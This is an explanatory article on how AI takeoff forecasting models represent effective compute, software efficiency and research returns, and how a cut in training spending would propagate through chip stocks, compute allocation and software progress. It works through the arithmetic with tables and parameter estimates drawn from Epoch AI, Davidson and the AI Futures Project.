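# How AI takeoff models represent effective compute when training spending changes

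## What takeoff models calculate and what effective compute means

An AI takeoff model is a mathematical model that forecasts how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve once AI systems do part of AI research. Forecasters use such models to estimate when AI will reach particular milestones and how many years will separate them. "Takeoff" is the period between two milestones, which vary by forecaster. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses later milestones in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its takeoff begins when AI can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer and ends at superintelligence, meaning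 AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Takeoff models calculate how advances in AI speed up further AI research. A company buys computer chips and divides their time between training new AI models, running experiments, and running existing models as researchers. Training produces a more capable model, which can do a larger share of AI research. The extra research yields better training methods, which make the next model more capable still. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so growth speeds up if each gain in capability adds enough research to outweigh that difficulty, and fades if it doesn't.

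A computer can simulate such a loop only if capability is expressed as a number. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, points out that test scores are a poor measure because AI models soon reach the top of any given test. Most takeoff models therefore track capability through its main input, the computation used in training, and adjust it for better software to get effective compute.

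### Training compute as a stock and a flow

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the model performs well on its training data. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both use FLOP, but their economics differ, as Epoch AI explains in *GATE* (2025), the description of its own takeoff model. Training is a fixed cost because a company can copy the trained weights to any number of machines without training again, whereas inference adds a cost each time the model is used.

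Training compute can be measured as a stock, the total FLOP a company has used for training to date, or as a flow, the FLOP it uses per year. According to Epoch AI's figures in *GATE*, one NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed supply a flow of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP per year, which adds 10²⁶ FLOP to the stock in four months.

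The training flow, *T*, is the number of FLOP per year used to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Cumulative training compute, *C*, is the sum of that flow over all years so far. If a company loses 90% of its budget, *T* falls at once, but *C* cannot fall because it counts training already done. The company also keeps the weights produced by that training.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

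Raw FLOP would be enough to track capability if training methods never changed. Researchers who study scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources that went into it, have found that simple functions of training compute predict performance well. But a company can reach the same performance with fewer FLOP by cleaning its training data, replacing the model's architecture or adjusting the training procedure. Takeoff models count all such improvements as software, including those to data.

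Ho explains the conversion with a graph of capability against training compute, on which each training method is a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left because it reaches every level of capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain. If the new method needs a third of the FLOP to reach the same capability, each FLOP is equivalent to three under the old method.

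Software efficiency, *S*, expresses this as a number: how many FLOP of a reference year one FLOP is worth with the software of a given date. Effective compute, *E*, is training compute after that adjustment, and its unit is the FLOP of the reference year. Suppose a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later its software has become three times as efficient. With 2025 as the reference year, the company's options for a new model look like this:

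| Training run | FLOP spent | Software efficiency | Effective compute (2025-FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10²⁶ |
| 2026, same capability at lower cost | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 10²⁶ |
| 2026, same number of FLOP | 10²⁶ | 3 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026, five times as many FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

In the last row, the two improvements multiply, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. The old model has not improved, because its weights have not changed since 2025. The company must use new FLOP to benefit from the new software.

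Takeoff models then turn effective compute into AI abilities, usually on a logarithmic scale. In *GATE*, AI begins to automate additional tasks once effective compute passes a threshold, and each tenfold increase after that adds the same share of tasks until AI can do them all. Forecasters therefore measure differences in effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Measuring AI capability by effective compute alone makes the arithmetic easy but requires a strong assumption. Two models with the same effective compute must count as equally capable, even if one gets it from a huge number of chips and the other from better methods. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Davidson's framework as ranking all current and future AIs on a one-dimensional scale, where more effective compute means more intelligence. Epoch AI acknowledges in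 *GATE* that its version leaves out the supply and quality of data, as well as the possibility that better methods help large training runs more than small ones. It keeps the measure because, in its reading of the evidence, few other factors predict AI progress as well.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain, in operations per second, and predicted human-level AI for 2010. Correcting this kind of forecast for better software requires a measurement of software progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) provided an early one.

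The two OpenAI researchers used AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, as their fixed baseline. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and counted the FLOP this took. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

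Hernandez and Brown then combined the two trends. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in FLOP between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency on their standard had improved 25-fold by 2018. Multiplying these gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in what they called effective compute. They defined this as how much more computation the methods of 2012 would need to match a 2018 model if scaled up with more compute, parameters and data but "nothing more clever than that". They labelled the estimate speculative and thought the efficiency part was probably too low. Their method measures efficiency gains only after some network has reached the standard, so it misses the advances that made AlexNet possible.

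In the same year, Ajeya Cotra used effective compute in a long-range forecast, in a report that became known as "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and converted expected software progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the resulting median date for human-level AI as 2050. Cotra's forecast did not include AI that speeds up AI research, which later takeoff models added.

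### How fast compute and software grow

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. Epoch AI puts the 90% interval at four to six times per year, and estimates that one very large run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same fivefold rate and calculates that if it continued until 2030, the largest runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as at the time of the report. Most of the growth comes from higher spending, since the cost of training grows by a factor of about 3.5 per year.

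Software efficiency is much harder to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, a weighted average of four earlier measurements that puts growth at about 2.5 times per year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight goes to inference efficiency, the fall in compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. The paper also uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the research labour that a stock of chips can supply by running AI models. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to training efficiency.

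Other estimates for language models are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three: a halving of the required training compute every eight months (about 2.8 times per year), a guess of four times per year by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and about three times per year, derived from the prices of openly available models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times per year.

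Ho's best guess, from February 2026, is higher, at ten times per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He argues that the published measurements miss much of the progress in post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to reason or to carry out tasks. The published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1 to 300 times per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and also found a median of about ten, but its results ranged from 2 to 400, and the researchers consider the method quite unreliable. A rate near three therefore has more support from measurements. The case for ten depends on a judgment about what the measurements leave out, which is plausible because post-training has become a large part of how companies build their best models.

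The difference matters for any forecast about a cut in spending. When both factors grow steadily, effective compute grows by the product of their annual growth factors. The table below keeps training compute growing fivefold per year, varies the software rate, and shows each factor's contribution in orders of magnitude.

| Software efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Share of the growth due to software |
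|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 30% |
| 2.5× | 12.5× | 36% |
| 3× | 15× | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 59% |
| 50× | 250× | 71% |

If the low figures are right, AI progress comes mainly from buying more compute, and if the high figures are right, it comes mainly from research. Progress would still depend on money in the second case, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

### Three takeoff models

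Davidson's Full Takeoff Model estimates how long takeoff lasts from the gap in effective compute between two levels of AI capability and how fast effective compute grows. Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20% of them. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seems plausible to him. Effective compute grows as software and chip performance per dollar improve and as spending on the largest training run rises. In a simplified version with human effort alone, it grows by half an order of magnitude per year, so takeoff lasts eight years. In the full model, AI automates more and more of the research, and takeoff lasts five years. When Davidson varied the uncertain inputs over many simulations, the median fell to about three years, and the middle 80% of results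 ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) places the loop inside a model of the whole economy. One module converts investment into effective compute, a second converts effective compute into automated work, and a third calculates how automated work raises economic output. Part of that output is reinvested in chips and research. An imaginary planner chooses the investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. GATE therefore calculates training spending, whereas a company or government considering a cut would want to set it as an input.

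The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, focuses on research inside a leading AI developer. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, and finally improves itself after human researchers have become obsolete. The model bases its effective-compute requirement on a trend in test results, the length of coding tasks (measured in human working time) that AI can complete, rather than on a comparison with the brain. In most of its simulations, software accounts for most of the progress towards human-level AI.

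### When spending falls

Spending on training could stop rising if investors withdrew, a government capped the size of training runs, or a company halted training because it considered its next model unsafe. Hao and Merrill (2026) give some support to the possibility that investors withdraw. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, they found that, under most of their assumptions about demand, training compute has grown faster than the rate that would maximise a developer's profit.

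As long as training compute grows fivefold a year, the last twelve months account for four fifths of all the FLOP ever spent on training, and a forecaster can be careless about how to value the older fifth. After a deep cut in spending, new FLOP arrive slowly and old ones make up nearly the whole stock, while researchers go on improving the software with whatever compute they have left. A model then has to assign a value to FLOP that a company spent years earlier on worse software, and its forecast depends on that value.

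## From training spending to training compute

To predict the effect of a spending cut, a forecaster first has to estimate how much it reduces the training flow, *T*. Chips keep working for years after a company buys them, so *T* can stay high long after purchases stop. *T* can also fall sharply while spending stays the same, if the company leaves its chips idle or uses them for other work.

### What a dollar buys

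According to *GATE*, an H100 costs about $30,000, or roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. That price holds for small orders, but a large training cluster also needs cooling, power supply, fast connections between the chips, electricity and specialised staff.

According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of performance per dollar. Because these gains depend on cumulative spending, a change in the annual research budget takes a long time to affect chips. If growth in annual spending rose from 5% to 17%, it would take about eight years for cumulative spending to start growing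 faster than 10% a year.

The leading AI developers mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It counts capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing speed. (It defines an H100 by its speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice the speed given in *GATE*, so a forecaster who mixes the two conventions will be wrong by a factor of two.)

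OpenAI's spending in 2025 illustrates the conversion. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that its capacity grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during the year. The average was very roughly a million, so each H100-equivalent cost about $16,000 for the year. At the speed given in *GATE*, a million H100s could perform 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, assumes that they achieve 40% of their full speed. OpenAI would then have had about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for all purposes.

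Every step in this calculation is uncertain, and the price of compute can change without any decision by the company. Rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, so a fixed budget bought nearly a quarter less chip time.

### The installed stock of chips

*GATE* tracks hardware with one equation. Let *Q* be the capacity of all installed chips in FLOP per year, *I* the yearly spending on new chips, and *H* the FLOP per year that a dollar buys. Then

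change in *Q* per year = *I* × *H* − 0.3 × *Q*

New purchases add capacity at the current *H*, and depreciation removes it at 30% a year. If purchases stop, three quarters of the capacity is left after one year and about 55% after two.

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. They sold about 13 million of these in 2025. If 30% of the stock depreciates each year, replacing it would take only 6 million, so buyers could cut their orders by more than half without shrinking the stock. If they kept buying 13 million a year, the stock would grow towards 44 million, the level at which depreciation cancels purchases. Flat spending would raise the stock further, because each year's chips provide more compute per dollar.

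Capacity also lags chip sales because chips take time to deliver and install. If installation takes three months, only 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. If sales had then stopped suddenly, the number running would have kept rising until the other 4 million were installed.

The 30% rate is probably too high for a period without purchases. It includes both chips breaking and chips becoming obsolete because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. An obsolete chip still performs as many FLOP as when it was new, so a company with no newer chips to switch to would keep it running and lose capacity only through breakdowns.

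Rapid expansion is expensive in *GATE*. Chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised equipment, so the cost of new capacity rises faster than the amount bought:

total cost = *Q* ÷ (*p* × *a* × *H*) × [(1 + *a* × *I* × *H* ÷ *Q*)ᵖ − 1]

Here *I* is what the chips would cost without any rush, *a* determines how soon the extra cost begins, and *p* determines how steeply it rises. Epoch AI uses values of *p* above 2. With *p* = 3 and *a* = 1, chosen only for illustration, buying at a rate that adds 10% to the stock in a year costs about 10% more than the normal price, and buying at a rate that doubles the stock costs 2.3 times the normal price. The equation adds no extra cost for buying less, so a buyer can stop for a year without penalty. Making up the missed purchases quickly is expensive, however, and more so because the stock has shrunk in the meantime.

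These costs apply to the whole world's supply. A single company can expand faster by taking chips from other users. OpenAI had room to do this at the end of 2025, when it used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that if two leading companies with a combined 20% of the world's compute quadrupled theirs every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. When a company gives up rented chips, the cloud provider can rent them to a competitor, so a cut at one company might not reduce the world's training compute at all.

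### Better chips and better software

Better chips raise *H*, which affects only new purchases. Better software raises *S* for every chip in operation, including the oldest. *GATE* includes this difference in its equation for effective capacity, *Q* × *S*, which can be written as

growth rate of *Q* × *S* = growth rate of *S* − 0.3 + *I* × *H* ÷ *Q*

A company that starts with 100 units of capacity has 74 left after a year of depreciation. It then spends what 30 units cost a year earlier and gets 45, because chips have improved by 49%, which brings its total to 119. If software efficiency has tripled over the year, those 119 units do as much useful work as 357 would have done with the old software. With the same software gains but no purchases, the remaining 74 units would do the work of 222, so effective capacity would still more than double.

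Hardware and software progress are not completely separate, because some software improvements need new chips. For example, the A100, the H100's predecessor, does not support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it gains nothing from training methods that rely on it.

Multiplying installed capacity by today's software efficiency is correct because capacity refers to computation the chips have yet to do, and they can run the new training program as easily as the old one. Whether a model may also apply today's software efficiency to FLOP already spent is a separate question, and *GATE* uses a different equation for the largest training run.

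### Training's share of the chips and the length of a run

AI developers use their chips for research and for serving customers. R&D compute is the part that goes to experiments, automated researchers (AI models that do research work) and final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. AI 2027 projected that a leading company in the near future would use 35% of all its compute for experiments, 20% for generating artificial training data and 5% to 10% for running automated researchers.

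Suppose that final training runs use a tenth of OpenAI's estimated 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They would then use about 10²⁷ FLOP per year, and a run that used all the training chips for six months would use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Developers have also increased the compute used in their largest training runs by making the runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compared the actual training compute of frontier models with what the same hardware could have supplied in one year. Actual compute grew 4.8-fold per year, while the one-year figure grew only 3.2-fold. The two trends meet around 2029, when the typical frontier run would last a full year. Growth in training compute would then slow to 3.2-fold per year unless developers added chips faster.

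Epoch AI considers training runs much longer than a year unlikely because a developer who waits can start with better chips and software and more money, and may overtake a competitor who started earlier. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the economic limit at about nine months, which runs would reach around 2027. Both limits assume rapid progress. Epoch AI notes that when spending falls and improvements slow down, waiting brings less benefit and longer runs make sense. A developer with fewer chips could then still train a large model by taking more time. This would put more of the available FLOP into a single model without raising *T*.

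### Three kinds of spending cut

People use "spending cut" to mean at least three things. A company may buy fewer chips, run fewer of the chips it has, or move chips from training to other work.

*T* falls slowly when a company stops buying chips, but an order, for instance from a government, to run only a tenth of the chips reduces it immediately. The factor by which *T* immediately falls is the cut factor, *k*, which is 10 in this example. A company that rents chips can also reduce *T* immediately by ending its contracts.

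The table compares the two cases for a company with a training flow of 10²⁷ FLOP per year, a constant share of chips for training, and GATE's 30% depreciation. In the second case, the idle chips serve as spares, so the company can keep a tenth of its original capacity running for years without buying new chips. Amounts are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Years after the event | Purchases stop: training flow per year | Purchases stop: FLOP added since | Only a tenth runs: training flow per year | Only a tenth runs: FLOP added since |
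|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 19.8 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 25.9 | 1 | 5 |
| 7.7 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 1 | 7.7 |

If the company stops purchases, its rate of training takes almost eight years to fall to the level that the order requires on the first day. By then, the company has done about four times as much training as it would have under the order.

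The effect on cumulative training compute, *C*, is just as uneven. If *T* had grown fivefold per year until the event, *C* would be 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at that point. Over the following year, *C* would grow by a factor of 5 if *T* kept growing at the same rate, 2.4 if purchases stopped, and only 1.16 under the order. A forecaster who enters "spending falls by 90%" into a model without specifying which spending could therefore mean a mild slowdown or a near standstill.

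Moving chips between uses can offset a spending cut or have the same effect as one. If the company stopped buying chips, it could hold *T* at its original level by raising training's share of the chips from 10% to 13.5% in the first year and continuing to raise it until training used every chip after 7.7 years. To do this, it would have to give up experiments and customers.

Conversely, the company could move nine tenths of its training chips to experiments. *T* would fall tenfold, as it would under the order. But if experiments had 35% of all chips before, they would now have 44%, whereas an order that applied equally to every use would leave them with 3.5% of the original total. So two companies with the same training flow could have very different prospects for improving their software.

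### How the models set spending and shares

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on the largest training run equals the world's spending on AI computation multiplied by the fraction that goes to that run. Davidson guesses that world spending doubles about every three years. Once companies and governments "wake up" to the value of AI, the fraction triples every year until it reaches a cap. He assumes they will wake up when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. After that point, the share of the world's AI compute that runs automated software researchers also rises, to a cap of about 20%.

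Davidson chose these rates by judgment, without modelling revenues or investors in detail. The rates respond to progress in AI, and total spending also responds to economic growth. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each period's output determines how much capital and compute are available in the next, so the training budget grows when automation enlarges the economy. The preset rates only describe increases in spending, so a user who wants to study a cut has to override them. The model then has no rule for moving chips between uses to reduce the cut's effect.

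The planner in *GATE* chooses how much to invest and how to divide compute between training and inference, so it would divide compute differently if a user made chips scarcer. But software research in *GATE* requires money and has no allotment of chips, so the model cannot represent a company that stops training to run more experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, pointed out that *GATE* does not discuss how much compute goes to research experiments as opposed to training and inference.

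The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses projections of a leading developer's compute and workforce as inputs. AI 2027 projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold per year, as the world's total grew 2.25-fold and the company's share grew 1.5-fold. The newer model assumes slower growth in compute and staff, which alone delays its forecast for superhuman coding by about a year. A user can impose a cut by entering lower numbers for compute.

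The model then divides compute between training, experiments and automated coding in fixed percentages, so a tenfold cut reduces each tenfold. A real company would probably adjust these percentages. If it needed the best possible model by a certain date, it would do better to run experiments first and train at the end, when its software was most efficient. The takeoff model doesn't allow this, so it tends to overstate how much a cut would harm a company that plans well.

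## How software efficiency grows and why it needs compute

Researchers improve AI software largely by experiment. They train models with a new method, compare the results with the old one and keep what works. A company that loses most of its chips therefore loses software progress as well as training. Takeoff models estimate how much it loses with a law that economists first used for research in general:

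growth rate of *S* = *R* ÷ *S*^β

*R* is research effort, the amount of useful research a company does per year. The exponent β is research difficulty, and it determines how quickly further gains become harder as *S* rises. If β were zero, constant effort would improve software by the same percentage every year. With a positive β, each percentage point takes more effort than the last. (The growth rate is the continuous one, so tripling every year counts as the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.)

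If β is 0.5, *S*^β doubles when software becomes four times as efficient, and the same researchers with the same chips then make progress half as fast. If *S* has been tripling every year, the company must raise its research effort by 73% a year to maintain that rate. With constant effort, *S* would reach 2.4 after one year, 7 after three and 14 after five, instead of 3, 27 and 243. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because it continues at a steady rate only while research effort keeps rising.

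METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated the cost of such gains using data from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If that cost rose with a β of 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency would cost about $207,000, the second $293,000 and the third $414,000. METR also spent more than $10,000 on AI agents attempting the same task. Its preliminary estimate is that humans are better value than agents for budgets above a threshold somewhere between zero and $3,000.

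### Estimates of research difficulty

Most published estimates are of a related number, the returns to software research, *r*. If doubling all the research effort to date doubles software efficiency, *r* is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2. Under the growth law, *r* equals 1 ÷ β. Once AI has taken over the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes the usual way to estimate *r*, which is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples each year while inputs double, *r* is about 1.6 and β about 0.63. An error in measured software progress therefore causes an error in β. Epoch AI notes that existing estimates of *r* assume software efficiency triples each year. If it actually grows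 tenfold each year, *r* roughly doubles and β roughly halves.

Estimates differ a good deal even among people who use similar models. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with AI 2027, gives Davidson's best guess as 2 in 2022 and 1.2 more recently, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median as about 4. Taken at face value, those numbers correspond to a β of 0.5, 0.83 and 0.25. These values are not quite comparable with β in the growth law, because the estimates also include gains in ability that efficiency measurements miss. A β for training efficiency alone would be higher. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think that doubling is too little.

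Diminishing returns may also come partly from crowding among researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes improvements getting harder to find from parallel researchers getting in each other's way. An *r* of 1 could mean a β of 1 with no crowding, or a β of 0.5 in a field where doubling the number of researchers adds only 41% to research effort. A cut in compute would affect the two cases differently, because a smaller research project suffers less from crowding.

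### What counts as research effort

The three takeoff models use the same kind of law but define *R* differently. In *GATE*, research effort depends on how much money the planner invests in software R&D. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that better software then can't be used directly for further research, because it has to raise economic output first and the planner has to invest part of the increase. They think this makes *GATE*'s takeoff too slow, and that its default ceiling on software efficiency, 10,000 times today's level, is far too low. The Full Takeoff Model allows a factor of 10¹². At threefold growth per year, software would reach *GATE*'s ceiling in a little over eight years.

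*GATE* uses money as the input to software progress, which has an odd result when chips become scarce. If a government ordered a company to switch off nine tenths of its chips but left its research budget alone, software in the model would keep improving at the old rate. If the company instead lost its research budget and kept its chips, software progress would slow sharply.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model combines labour, capital and compute in research on chips and software. Software research needs compute for experiments and for running the AI systems that have taken over research tasks, so a cut to all R&D compute reduces both.

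The AI Futures Model has the most detailed account. It calculates research effort as research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, the rate at which a company can carry out experiments. Throughput, *X*, combines experiment compute, *K*, with coding labour, *L*:

*X* = [*α* × (*K*^0.65)^ρ + (1 − *α*) × (*L*^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1. The inner exponents represent diminishing returns, so ten times as much experiment compute counts as only 4.5 times as much. Ten times as much coding labour counts as only 3.2 times as much, since some programming has to be done in sequence. *L* includes human programmers and AI coders. The model combines their work across many coding tasks, where extra work on one barely makes up for too little on another, so a few tasks that AI can't do limit how much the rest contribute.

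The parameter ρ determines how well compute and labour can replace each other in research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same kind of formula but expresses this substitutability as an elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Extra labour can largely make up for missing compute if the elasticity is above 1, but each input is worth less without the other if it is below 1. The AI Futures Model's default corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87, so the two inputs are slight complements.

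Even slight complementarity puts a ceiling on research speed when compute is fixed. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which progress could become at most 100 times as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers the company added or how clever they were. The ceiling is very uncertain. The AI Futures Model's 90% interval for the ceiling with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the present speed.

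In the model, better research taste can overcome that limit, because researchers with better taste learn more from the same experiments. The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and that of someone at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. This estimate is based partly on opinion. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which taste alone accounted for 3.25.

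AI taste improves as effective compute rises. With fixed chips, software progress therefore accelerates if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. The AI Futures Project reports that this happens in 38% of simulations. In the median case, if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before.

A spending cut doesn't immediately reduce taste, because the company keeps its researchers and its best model. It does reduce experiment compute (*K*), and it reduces coding labour (*L*) to the extent that AI does the coding, so losing chips hurts a company more if it has automated more of its research. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight in experiment throughput (*X*) before the cut. If experiment compute falls tenfold and human programmers do all the coding, throughput falls to 45% of its former level. If AI does all the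 coding and the chips running it are also cut tenfold, throughput falls to 27%.

### How strongly research depends on compute

Forecasters summarise this dependence with the compute elasticity of research, ε, which is the percentage by which research effort falls when experiment compute falls by 1%. If ε stays the same over a large cut, dividing compute by *k* divides research effort by *k*^ε. With an ε of 0.5, a company that loses 90% of its experiment compute keeps about 32% of its research effort.

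In the AI Futures Model, ε is 0.65 multiplied by compute's share of throughput. It rises as a cut deepens, because experiments become the scarcer input, and approaches 0.65 as coding labour becomes abundant. A single value is therefore an approximation, but it is more accurate late in takeoff, when experiment compute is almost the only constraint.

The AI Futures Model takes its present-day value from a poll of AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also relied on two earlier informal polls, whose results show how little evidence supports such a number. In a Twitter poll, 185 respondents estimated how much faster their own research would go with ten times as much compute. The median was between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the high end of that range. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median speed-up of 1.18 times for the same increase, with answers from 1.01 to more than 1.5.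 With a tenth of their compute, they expected to work at 60% of their current speed, with answers from 20% to 100%.

Only the last question is about a cut. Its median answer gives an ε of 0.22, and the answers range from 0 to 0.7, which covers nearly every position in the debate. Safety researchers also tend to need less compute than people who build frontier models. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore guessed a lower speed for frontier researchers, 40% of their current speed, which gives an ε of 0.4. For a thirtyfold cut they guessed 22%, or an ε of 0.45. Another weakness, which they don't correct, is that the poll asked people about their own work. One researcher with few chips can still use what better-equipped colleagues discover, but a company-wide cut would leave everyone short of chips.

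Two other guesses come from a LessWrong comment on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. The commenter expected a fivefold cut in compute to slow software progress by a factor of about 2 if the human research staff stayed the same, and by a factor of 3.5 if AI did all the research. These correspond to an ε of 0.43 and 0.78. The second is higher because the cut would also reduce the number of AI researchers, but progress would still slow by less than a factor of five because each remaining AI researcher would be as fast and capable as before.

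The table shows how each value changes the growth of *S* immediately after a tenfold cut, if software efficiency had been tripling every year.

| Basis for the estimate | ε | Research effort left | Growth of *S* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of six safety researchers | 0.22 | 60% | 1.9× |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for frontier researchers | 0.40 | 40% | 1.6× |
| LessWrong comment, human research staff | 0.43 | 37% | 1.5× |
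| AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labour | 0.65 | 22% | 1.3× |
| LessWrong comment, fully automated research | 0.78 | 17% | 1.2× |

These rates would then keep falling as improvements got harder, but more gradually than before the cut, because a company making slower progress uses up the easy ideas more slowly. With a β of 0.5 and an ε of 0.4, *S* would be 4.4 after five years, compared with 14 for a company that kept its research effort constant. Overall capability also depends on training, so its slowdown has to be calculated separately.

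Values around 0.4 seem reasonable for a company whose researchers are mostly human, and values above 0.5 for one that has automated its research, but neither is based on a measurement. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers said that the time needed to run experiments would limit progress even with abundant AI labour. They also thought AI could get much more out of limited compute by designing better experiments, catching bugs and stopping failed runs early. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that disagreements this wide need direct tests. A company could run one by giving some of its research teams a tenth of their usual chips for a few months.

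The size of experiments may matter as well as their number. One version of the formula, from the LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, replaces compute with the number of "near-frontier-sized" experiments, each using 1% as much compute as a frontier training run. This number normally barely grows, because frontier runs grow along with the company's chips. After a tenfold cut in compute, the number depends on what counts as the frontier. The company can run as many experiments as before if the frontier is its next training run, which is also ten times smaller, but only a tenth as many if its researchers need to test ideas at the scale of the model they already have.

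### Algorithms that only help at large scale

The growth law attributes all software progress to research effort. Some of the measured progress may instead come from growth in training compute, and that part would end when compute stops growing. Epoch AI gives a reason to suspect this by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Tenfold yearly progress would make the later model's software about a million times as efficient, but the two models have broadly similar designs.

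An algorithm is scale-dependent if its advantage grows with the size of the training run. On a graph of capability against training compute, it makes the line steeper instead of just moving it to the left. When companies train larger models, they get a bigger efficiency gain from an algorithm they already had. Someone measuring software progress from outside would mistake this for a stream of new discoveries.

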